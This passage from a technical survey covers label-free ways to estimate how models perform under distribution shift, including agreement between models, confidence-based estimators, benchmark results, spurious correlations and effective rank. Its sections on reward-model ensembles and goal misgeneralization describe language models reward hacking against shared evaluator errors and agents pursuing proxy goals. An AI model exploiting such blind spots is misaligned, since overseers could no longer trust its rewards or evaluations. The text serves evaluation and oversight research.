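Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, explain the match in a simple case. Inputs from two classes scatter around two opposite points in a bell-curve pattern, and each classifier separates them with a flat boundary. To imitate training from a random start, they give each classifier the weights

$$w = s\,w^\ast + t\,\epsilon,\qquad s^2+t^2=1,$$

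where $w^\ast$ is the best possible ID classifier and $\epsilon$ is a random direction at right angles to it. More training corresponds to a larger $s$.

If the shift only moves the classes closer together or increases their scatter, it multiplies the transformed accuracy of every linear classifier by the same factor $m$. For instance, doubling the standard deviation of the scatter gives $m=0.5$. Accuracy-on-the-line therefore holds exactly for any set of linear classifiers.

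Agreement follows the same line only if the classifiers are also dissimilar enough. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two classifiers' weight vectors, after adjusting for how the inputs vary in each direction. In a numerical search, a wide range of similarities worked for small shifts, but the range narrowed and moved towards zero for larger ones. This fits Saxena and colleagues' finding that lightly fine-tuned copies need a strong source of variation.

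Random starting weights help because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. Pairs of models with the same ID accuracies then have nearly the same similarity. But if the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, similarity differs from pair to pair and the agreement points scatter. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter found this pattern in CLIP features. On six of 19 CIFAR-10 corruptions, agreement fit a line noticeably worse than accuracy did, and the features varied along fewer directions. With one kind of noise, $R^2$ was 0.93 for accuracy but 0.78 for agreement. The built-in check is conservative here, because it rejects a shift on which accuracy fits a line fairly well.

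The paper also proves that if a model's accuracy is far from the accuracy line, the agreement between some pair of models must usually be far from it too. It presents this as a guarantee against false passes, which would be worse. But the theorem concerns distance from the accuracy line, which a developer can't draw without OOD labels. The developer can only see whether agreement fits some line, which may not be the accuracy line.

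### When models share a mistake

A shared mistake raises agreement as much as a shared correct answer. Suppose several networks learn to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and they all learn to judge by the background. Each network departs from this rule on a few photographs, for reasons unrelated to the animal, so a network that follows the background 90% of the time has an ID accuracy of 90%.

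The OOD photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass, and each background is as common as before. The networks still classify by the background, so each pair agrees exactly as often as it did in distribution. The table shows the earlier example with this change.

| | ID | OOD, different mistakes | OOD, same wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of first pair | 92% | 79.5% | 92% |
| Agreement of second pair | 84% | 69.0% | 84% |
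| Fitted slope and intercept | | 0.8 and −0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| Predicted accuracy of the 90% model | | 76.6% | 90% |

The true accuracy in the last column is 10%. If only half the animals had changed backgrounds, the true accuracy would be 50%, and the method would still predict 90%. The built-in check does not catch the error, because any number of pairs would lie perfectly on the line. Accuracy also lies on a line, but that line slopes the other way. The network with 95% ID accuracy gets 5% right OOD, and the one with 90% gets 10%. The next section describes real datasets in which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy.

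Retraining with new seeds is unlikely to solve this problem, as with the ink marks in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-lesion example. A developer can instead train models to disagree on unlabelled inputs, which a later section covers.

How much agreement proves depends on whether mistakes spread over many wrong answers or concentrate on one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, make this precise. They study a single model that answers a question about the same data drawn as a chart in eight visual styles, but the argument also applies to answers from several models. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer and $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong one. They call the errors diffuse at level $L$ if

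$$\beta\le\frac{1-p}{L}.$$

If the most common answer is wrong, its share is $\beta$, which under this condition cannot exceed $1/L$. A share above $1/L$ therefore guarantees that the most common answer is right. When mistakes split evenly between two wrong answers, $L=2$ and any share above one half is enough, but when all mistakes are the same, $L=1$ and even unanimous agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right.

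Suppose a model gives the correct answer for one of eight charts, the same wrong answer for five, and another wrong answer for two. Then $L=(7/8)/(5/8)=1.4$, and the threshold is 71%. Khanbayov and Kurban measured similar values. Among questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ for their three vision-language models was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 75% to 67%. Because these are medians, about half the wrong cases need a higher threshold. Measuring $L$ requires the right answers, so a developer has to estimate it on labelled data and assume the estimate holds on other data.

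Agreement was still informative in their tests. It separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, and on two of the three models it did better than the average log-probability the model gave its own words. But it became unreliable when they used it as a training target. They fine-tuned one model on its own majority answers in five runs. On chart types left out of the fine-tuning, agreement rose in every run while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points. The charts were all synthetic and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

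### Shared errors in language models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their answers are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases.

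Kim and colleagues used one strong model's answers to grade the other models, and took each model's agreement with the grader as an estimate of its accuracy. The estimates were too high for models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct, and too low for stronger ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

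Some researchers express this overlap as an effective number of independent models. If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.39)\approx 2.2$ independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt, but much of the overlap remained. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones,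 and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

A single model's agreement with itself has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

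These studies are evidence against the assumption that models built by different teams make different mistakes, and therefore against inferring high accuracy from high agreement. None of them directly measures the error of ALine, which can tolerate shared mistakes as long as ID and OOD agreement keep the relation to accuracy that it relies on.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors do more damage when another system optimizes against them. A *reward model* scores a language model's responses, usually after training on human choices between responses. Developers use these scores to train the language model, which may then learn to produce unusual responses that score highly without being good. This is called *reward hacking*. One defence is to use an *ensemble* of reward models, on the theory that a bad response may get a high score from one of them but not from all.

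*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all members share some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which again suggests that light fine-tuning leaves copies too similar.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement between members cannot reveal these errors. Suppose the error of member $j$ on a response is $c+u_j$, where all members share $c$, and $u_j$ is specific to member $j$ and independent of the rest. With $J$ members, the variance of the error in their average score and the expected disagreement between them are

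$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ does not appear in the second formula. If both variances are 0.5, going from one member to four lowers the variance of the average error from 1 to 0.625, but adding more members can never lower it below 0.5. Four members that disagree very little may be accurate, or they may all have the same large error.

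They also prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these two cases. If the true quality of some responses increases by any amount and every member's error on those responses decreases by the same amount, the scores do not change. Garg and colleagues' theorem involves the same kind of ambiguity. To detect a shared error, the developer needs outside evidence of quality or a further assumption.

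In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Even so, on school mathematics problems, an ensemble of five overstated the quality of the selected answer less than its single members did, and the share of selected answers that were correct was about 3 points higher. However, the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems it attempted. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model against an ensemble for longer. Accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

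### What agreement can reveal about goals

A developer could also compare the goals of separately trained agents, by placing them in new situations and recording whether they do the same thing. In CoinRun, this would mean moving the coin and checking which agents go to it. Suppose a share $q$ of training runs produces agents that seek the coin, while the rest produce agents that run to the end of the level. If all are competent, two randomly chosen agents do the same thing with probability

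$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Agreement is 50% when the runs split evenly between the two goals, which would be a useful warning that training has not determined the goal. But it is 82% whether nine runs in ten learn the intended goal or only one in ten does, and 100% whether every run learns to seek the coin or every run learns to go to the end of the level. Agreement can therefore show that goals vary between training runs, but not that all the runs share a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ignored the moved coin, so agreement between them would probably have looked reassuring.

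Agreement is better suited to finding a rare exception, such as the white-gem agent, one of 512, in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiment. A developer about to release that agent could train a few others and see that it behaved differently, provided the test included a choice that separates the two goals, such as the one between the white gem and the yellow line. A developer with a typical agent would probably never learn that the exception was possible, because five further runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing one.

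Low agreement is ambiguous too, because two incompetent agents that get stuck in different places also disagree. The developer would have to check separately that each agent is competent before attributing their disagreement to different goals.

For the largest language models, training several copies from scratch is usually too expensive. Repeating only the fine-tuning costs much less, but the copies share whatever tendencies the model acquired in pretraining.

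## Confidence-based estimates and the problem of spurious correlation

A developer with only one trained copy of a model can still use its confidence to estimate its accuracy on OOD inputs. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its *confidence* on an input is the highest of these. The simplest estimator uses the average confidence on the OOD inputs as the accuracy estimate. Networks are often too confident out of distribution, so this estimate is often too high.

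### Average thresholded confidence

The method that Garg and colleagues proposed, average thresholded confidence (ATC), counts inputs instead of averaging their confidence. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on the labelled ID validation set.
2. Choose the threshold $t$ at which the share of validation inputs with confidence below $t$ equals that error.
3. Find the share of OOD inputs with confidence below $t$. This is the estimated OOD error.

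Suppose a model gets eight of ten validation images right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.64, 0.55.

Its error is 20%, so the threshold must leave two images below it, and $t=0.70$ will do. On ten OOD images, the confidences are

0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.83, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.48.

Four are below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence gives 74%. A third method, difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence (from 85.4% to 74%) from the ID accuracy, which gives 68.6%.

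ATC matches only the number of low-confidence inputs to the number of errors, and assumes the two numbers will still match out of distribution. The two validation images below the threshold may not be the two the model got wrong.

The table shows average errors in percentage points from Garg and colleagues' tests. They first rescaled each model's confidence to match its ID accuracy. Their version of ATC used the entropy of all the probabilities instead of only the highest probability.

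| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews by new writers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same types as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new types | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
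| Objects, new types | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but on new types of animal or object its errors were too large for most uses.

### Other estimators based on a model's outputs

Several other methods use more than the confidence on single inputs:

- The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. It is large when predictions are confident and spread over many classes.
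- The dispersion score groups inputs by predicted class and measures how far the centres of these groups lie from the overall centre in the model's feature space.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often slightly altered copies of an input get the same answer.
- Confidence optimal transport measures how much probability one would have to move to turn the OOD predictions into the mix of labels in the ID data. A variant applies a threshold to the cost of each move.

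For example, with two inputs and two classes, the scaled nuclear norm is 1 if the model confidently puts the inputs in different classes, 0.71 if it confidently puts both in the same class, and 0.5 if it gives every class a probability of one half.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* that the nuclear norm was the best of 12 such measures at ranking models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.76 for ATC. It became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others. How the measures compare also depends on which models are included. On ImageNetV2, a re-collected set of photographs, the nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.939 in this study but only 0.260 in ODP-Bench, which used a different pool of models. ATC's correlation was 0.99 in both.

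### Results of ODP-Bench

ODP-Bench, from October 2025, is the broadest comparison of these methods. Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between each estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies. Some earlier papers compared only models of the same architecture and mostly found correlations above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which makes the task harder but closer to the choice developers face.

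The table shows five of the estimators on 11 of the datasets.

| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Thresholded transport | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 0.934 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.596 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.797 |
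| PACS (new visual styles) | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 0.769 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.618 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen to fool a classifier) | 0.503 | 0.197 | 0.818 | 0.530 | 0.135 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospitals) | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.668 | 0.632 |
| TerraInc (new cameras) | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.355 | −0.062 | 0.440 |
| Waterbirds (spurious correlation) | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.194 | −0.883 | 0.449 |
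| CelebA (spurious correlation) | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.027 | −0.825 | 0.498 |
| CheXpert (spurious correlation) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.853 | 0.327 |

By the benchmark's standard of $\rho>0.7$, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and thresholded transport on 18. Neighbourhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. The other six estimators were each effective on at most seven datasets.

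Many of the estimators did well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the main test in earlier papers. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10-C, though only four were on ImageNet-C. The three datasets built on a spurious correlation had the lowest average correlations of all 29: 0.059 for Waterbirds, 0.042 for CelebA and −0.248 for CheXpert. In each case the OOD test set was a subgroup that breaks a pattern in the training data. The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. According to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The CheXpert test set contains chest X-rays of women who are ill.

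Each of these three results comes from 30 models, covering six combinations of architecture and pretraining with five random seeds each. If the models' scores were unrelated to their accuracy, $\rho$ would typically fall within about 0.2 of zero. Agreement's 0.162 on CelebA is therefore indistinguishable from no relation, particularly since the test set has only 180 images. Its −0.530 on CheXpert is harder to attribute to chance, although models that differ only in their seed are not fully independent.

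Two estimators each scored above 0.7 on one of these datasets. Difference of confidences scored 0.825 on Waterbirds, and the dispersion score reached 0.782 on CheXpert. However, difference of confidences scored −0.752 on CheXpert, and the dispersion score fell to −0.850 on a dataset of online comments, so a developer without labels would not have known which estimator to trust.

### Is the spurious correlation responsible?

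Every input in these test sets also has the same correct label, which alone can explain why the transport methods ranked models almost exactly backwards. Suppose half the birds in the ID data are waterbirds, and the test set contains only waterbirds. A model that labels 90% of them correctly produces a mix of labels far from the ID mix, so the method predicts low accuracy. A model that labels only 50% correctly matches the ID mix, so the method predicts higher accuracy for it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the transport methods assume little change in the mix of labels.

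To test whether single-label test sets also explain the other failures, they returned to PACS, which has seven object categories in four visual styles. They evaluated models on one category at a time, so every input again had the same label, but the categories had no strong spurious correlation with another attribute. They used five estimators that do not need a mix of classes. Across categories, correlations ranged from 0.737 to 0.878 for ATC and from 0.677 to 0.916 for agreement. A single-label test set is therefore not enough to make these estimators fail.

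This supports Yu and colleagues' view that the spurious correlation is largely responsible. But PACS differs from the faces and X-rays in other ways, and a stricter control would use the same images with and without the correlation. Spurious correlation also does not account for every failure in the benchmark. ATC and agreement performed poorly on Camelyon17 and TerraInc, which Yu and colleagues do not list among the datasets with a spurious correlation.

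Nine of the ten estimators were effective on NICO++, which helps narrow down the cause. Its OOD photographs show familiar objects in new surroundings, such as water or dim light. This change of background was harmless, probably because it was mostly a covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume this kind of shift.

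### Why a model can be confidently wrong

If a network has learned to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them, it classifies a waterbird in a field as a typical landbird. The more clearly the field is visible, the more confident the network is in the wrong answer.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. Its inputs have a genuine feature that fully determines the label and a spurious feature that is only correlated with it. Because the two features are correlated in the training data, the learned line depends on both. In large regions, the classifier is wrong but confident because the inputs are far from its boundary. For example, if it predicts the sign of the features' sum, an input with a genuine feature of 1 and a spurious feature of −3 scores −2. This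 prediction is wrong, but the classifier is as confident in it as in its correct prediction for an ordinary training input with both features equal to 1, which scores 2.

ATC can still work when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Garg and colleagues prove that it is exact for one family of simple classifiers, no matter how much the spurious correlation changes. Suppose a classifier adds a genuine feature to a background feature. The genuine feature is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2 for waterbirds and between −2.2 and −0.2 for landbirds, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive, and its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero.

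- Waterbirds on water have sums between 1.2 and 3.2, so the classifier gets them all right.
- Waterbirds on land have sums between −0.8 and 1.2, so it gets 40% of them wrong.

If the threshold is set at a distance of 0.4 from zero, 40% of the waterbirds on land fall below it, and none of the waterbirds on water do. Errors and low-confidence inputs both come only from the mismatched images, in equal numbers. If the share of mismatched images rises from 10% to 100%, the true error and the ATC estimate both rise from 4% to 40%.

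The result depends on the genuine feature having the same range out of distribution. If OOD waterbirds are harder to recognize, with a genuine feature between 0.2 and 1.2, the sums for those on land lie between −0.8 and 0.2. The classifier then gets 80% of them wrong, but only 60% have confidence below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 40% when the true accuracy is 20%.

Real data also include blurred or confusing images that follow the correlation, and these can determine the threshold. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's training images, so in a validation set with a similar mix, the threshold would depend almost entirely on mistakes on other faces and might not suit blond men at all. The table gives an invented example of two networks tested only on blond men.

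| | Wrong answers | Below the threshold | ATC estimate of accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on the person's sex | 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Relies on it less | 30% | 25% | 75% | 70% |

The second network has low confidence more often because it also uses the hair, which conflicts with the other evidence. ATC therefore ranks the worse network first. Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results on CelebA, where trained networks tend to confidently label blond men as not blond.

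The network's uncertainty is still somewhat informative. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues point out that networks are less certain on average about inputs that break the correlation, because the two features support different classes. This may be why ATC's correlations on the three datasets were weak but still positive. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) found a related signal in training images: small changes to an image flipped the network's prediction far more often if the image broke the correlation. Giving more weight to the images found this way raised accuracy on the worst subgroup of Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. But the network had already fitted those training images individually. It may apply its usual rule to a new image of a waterbird on land and give a stable wrong answer, which would be consistent with the poor result of neighbourhood invariance on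 Waterbirds.

Better calibration on ID data does not solve the problem either. *Calibration* means that, for example, 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are right. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied networks that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition are treated with a tube called a chest drain, so networks learn to use the drain as evidence of the condition. Suppose 75% of ID patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, but only 25% of those without one do. If an X-ray contains no other evidence, a well-calibrated network should give a probability of 75% when there is a drain and 25% when there isn't. If half the patients in each group have the condition after deployment, the right probability is 50% for both. The network then overestimates the probability of a collapsed lung for patients with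 a drain and underestimates it for the rest, because its probabilities still match the ID data.

In one study, a standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on cases that fit the pattern and 0.226, far below chance, on cases that broke it. Recalibrating the two groups separately brought both figures to 0.73. The test set had only 100 images, but the change is large and suggests that the network had learned to detect signs of the disease as well as the drain. The correction requires labelled validation data for each group, and knowledge of which feature is spurious and which patients have it.

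### Accuracy on the wrong line and on the curve

Spurious features can also disrupt the relation between ID and OOD accuracy that agreement-on-the-line depends on. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found cases where models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the type of object, and replaced many of the labels with wrong ones. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related. The relation was positive without the wrong labels, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all of them. In an experiment on coloured handwritten digits, the relation also turned negative as the number of wrong labels grew.

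On these datasets, the spurious correlation alone was not enough to reverse the relation. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features that have nothing to do with the right answer. These do little damage in distribution but can cause errors when their values shift. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If $k$ is the number of irrelevant features in use, the probability that the shift turns a positive answer negative is at least

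$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of the weights on these features, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights. $\sigma$ bounds the random variation in the shift, and $C$ is the classifier's highest score on any input before the shift. The formula applies when $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$. With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=10$, the bound is 71% for 40 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100.

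More training data of the same quality does not help, because it adds more wrong labels for the network to fit. In simulations with wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The satellite experiment is an extreme case, since each label had a 50% chance of corruption. Even so, a developer who chose the network with the best ID score would have tended to choose one that performed poorly OOD.

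With less extreme data, the line may bend instead of reversing. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which 90% of the examples belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority. In the OOD test sets, each group made up half. Accuracy is then

$$\text{ID}=0.9\,m+0.1\,r,\qquad \text{OOD}=0.5\,m+0.5\,r,$$

where $m$ and $r$ are the accuracies on the majority and the minority. On datasets with a spurious correlation, plotting $r$ against $m$ gave a crescent. Over part of it, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. For example, going from $m=90\%$ and $r=50\%$ to $m=94\%$ and $r=40\%$ raises ID accuracy from 86% to 88.6% but lowers OOD accuracy from 70% to 67%.

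Liang and colleagues also ran a stricter control than the one on PACS. They varied the strength of the spurious correlation in one dataset while keeping the number of images and the class and group sizes the same. A stronger correlation produced a more curved relation. The probit transform straightened the curve on datasets without a spurious correlation, but not on those with one.

They then compared agreement with accuracy. The two stayed almost equal when there was no spurious correlation, but agreement was higher than accuracy when there was one, so an estimate based on agreement would be too optimistic. Liang and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes, as in the example of the cows and camels.

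### Spurious features and proxy goals

A proxy goal resembles a spurious feature. In CoinRun, running to the end of the level always led to the coin during training, and in CelebA, blond people are usually women. These patterns no longer hold when the coin is moved or the test images show blond men. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature can be confidently wrong, and an agent that has learned to run to the end might also assign high probability to its actions. The estimators in ODP-Bench did worst on spurious-correlation shifts, which are the ones that most resemble goal misgeneralization.

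This is an analogy from image and text classifiers, since the benchmark includes no agents. Confidence in an action also differs from confidence in a label. An agent may be confident about how to get past an obstacle whatever goal it is pursuing, so its confidence might reveal even less about its goal than a classifier's confidence reveals about its accuracy.

Language-model agents learn spurious cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it is not. In one run, they added a tag resembling a reference to a web index to every factual question. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent's search-call rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% on the same problems without the tag. Programming-related tags, attached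 to the mathematics problems in training, had little comparable effect on factual questions. The agent had made little progress on the mathematics, which suggests that it picks up such cues only for tools it has learned to use well.

Yang and colleagues did not test any label-free estimator, and an unnecessary search is a much smaller fault than pursuing the wrong goal. But the agent's accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy would have shown almost nothing about the change in behaviour.

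## Effective rank and the geometry of representations

Agreement and confidence both come from a model's answers. Some researchers instead look for signs of future failure in the activations that produce those answers. Their main idea is that a network whose features vary in only a few independent ways may have lost information that its training task did not require but that could be useful on new inputs.

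To compute effective rank, researchers first run $N$ inputs through the network and record the activations of one layer, usually the last before the output, in a *feature matrix* with one row per input and one column per unit. They then centre the matrix by subtracting each column's average. A singular value decomposition of the centred matrix finds perpendicular directions in activation space and gives each one a *singular value*, $\sigma_k$, which is large if the features vary a lot in that direction and zero if they do not vary.

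### Three ways to count directions

The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, but in practice rounding errors make almost all singular values nonzero. *Numerical rank* therefore counts only those above a threshold, such as 1% of the largest.

*Effective rank* needs no threshold. It turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

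$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

*Participation ratio* uses the variance in each direction, which is proportional to $\lambda_k=\sigma_k^2$:

$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

If four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures give 4. They differ when some directions are stronger than others. Suppose a centred feature matrix has singular values 4, 1, 1 and 1. All four exceed the threshold, so the numerical rank is 4. The shares are 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which give an effective rank of about 3.17. The variances are 16, 1, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is $19^2/259\approx1.39$. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 20 very weak directions.

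| Measure | 4, 1, 1, 1 | The same, plus 20 values of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank (1% threshold) | 4 | 24 |
| Effective rank | 3.17 | 8.11 |
| Effective rank from variances | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Participation ratio | 1.39 | 1.42 |

Numerical rank counts a faint direction the same as a strong one, while participation ratio depends almost entirely on the strongest directions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls the variant in the third row "effective rank", the same name as the measure in the second row. Two papers can therefore report very different effective ranks for the same network.

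Centring the activations can also change whether effective rank appears to rise or fall. Suppose the average activation in the example lies in a direction of its own and adds a fifth singular value of 20 to the uncentred matrix, giving it an effective rank of 2.39. If further training reduces the fifth value to 4 and one of the three weaker values to 0.5, the uncentred effective rank rises to 3.77, while the centred one falls from 3.17 to 2.92. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) found that centring alone can reverse the apparent direction of change in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

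### RankMe

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) popularised effective rank as a label-free signal by using it to judge *self-supervised* image networks. These learn from unlabelled images, for instance by producing similar features for two crops of the same photograph. Developers usually evaluate the features by training a linear probe on them, which requires labels. The RankMe score is the effective rank of the network's outputs on about 25,600 of its training images, so it is an ID-only marker.

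The argument for effective rank is that a linear classifier can fit the labels closely only if the features have a high rank. The correct labels for 100 classes form a table with 100 independent patterns. A linear classifier cannot create new directions, so if the features vary in only 30, its output can match at most 31 of the patterns, including one from the constant term. A high rank is not enough, however, because the directions may be unrelated to the classes. The argument also applies strictly to the squared error of the fit, not to accuracy, since a linear classifier can get all 100 classes right from two directions if they are evenly spaced around a circle.

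Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five self-supervised methods and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ten other datasets. Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe generally did better, both on ImageNet and on unfamiliar data such as photographs of plant and animal species. But on a dataset of car models, the best networks from one method did not have the highest RankMe, and on satellite images the networks' scores were too similar to show a clear relation.

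They then used RankMe to choose training settings by taking the value that gave the highest rank. On ImageNet, the chosen networks were less than half a percentage point worse on average than those chosen with ImageNet labels. Results on the other datasets varied more. Choosing the temperature of the SimCLR method with RankMe gave an average accuracy of 56.4% on those datasets, compared with 54.7% when choosing with labels. For a similar setting in another method, DINO, choosing with RankMe gave 52.6% and choosing with labels gave 55.6%.

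An ID-only marker can work on other data only if the rank of the features on training images predicts their rank on new images. Garrido and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the two ranks across most datasets. The correlation was weaker for the car photographs, which overlap little with ImageNet. A developer who expects unusual inputs therefore has less reason to trust a rank computed on ID data.

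The paper warns that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of one method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance. Comparing architectures is also difficult because effective rank cannot exceed a network's number of output features. A network with 4,000 features can therefore have a higher effective rank than one with 1,000, even if its features are no more useful. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of two versions of DINOv3, a recent family of image networks. They have similar ImageNet accuracies, but the larger one is a clear outlier in RankMe. Researchers still use RankMe where labels are scarce. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, uses it to profile networks for medical tissue images at different magnifications.

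### Tests on speech and language models

*Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (Whetten, Maison and colleagues, 2025) compares the effective rank of thirty speech models after 50,000 training steps with their error rates after 200,000. This is a good test because it follows Garrido and colleagues' warning. The models have the same architecture and training method, and differ only in batch size (how much audio each training step uses) and the proportion of audio hidden from the model.

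| Task | Correlation of early rank with final error |
|---|---|
| English speech recognition, similar to the training data | −0.90 |
| Basque speech recognition | 0.16 |
| Recognizing speakers in another dataset | 0.32 |

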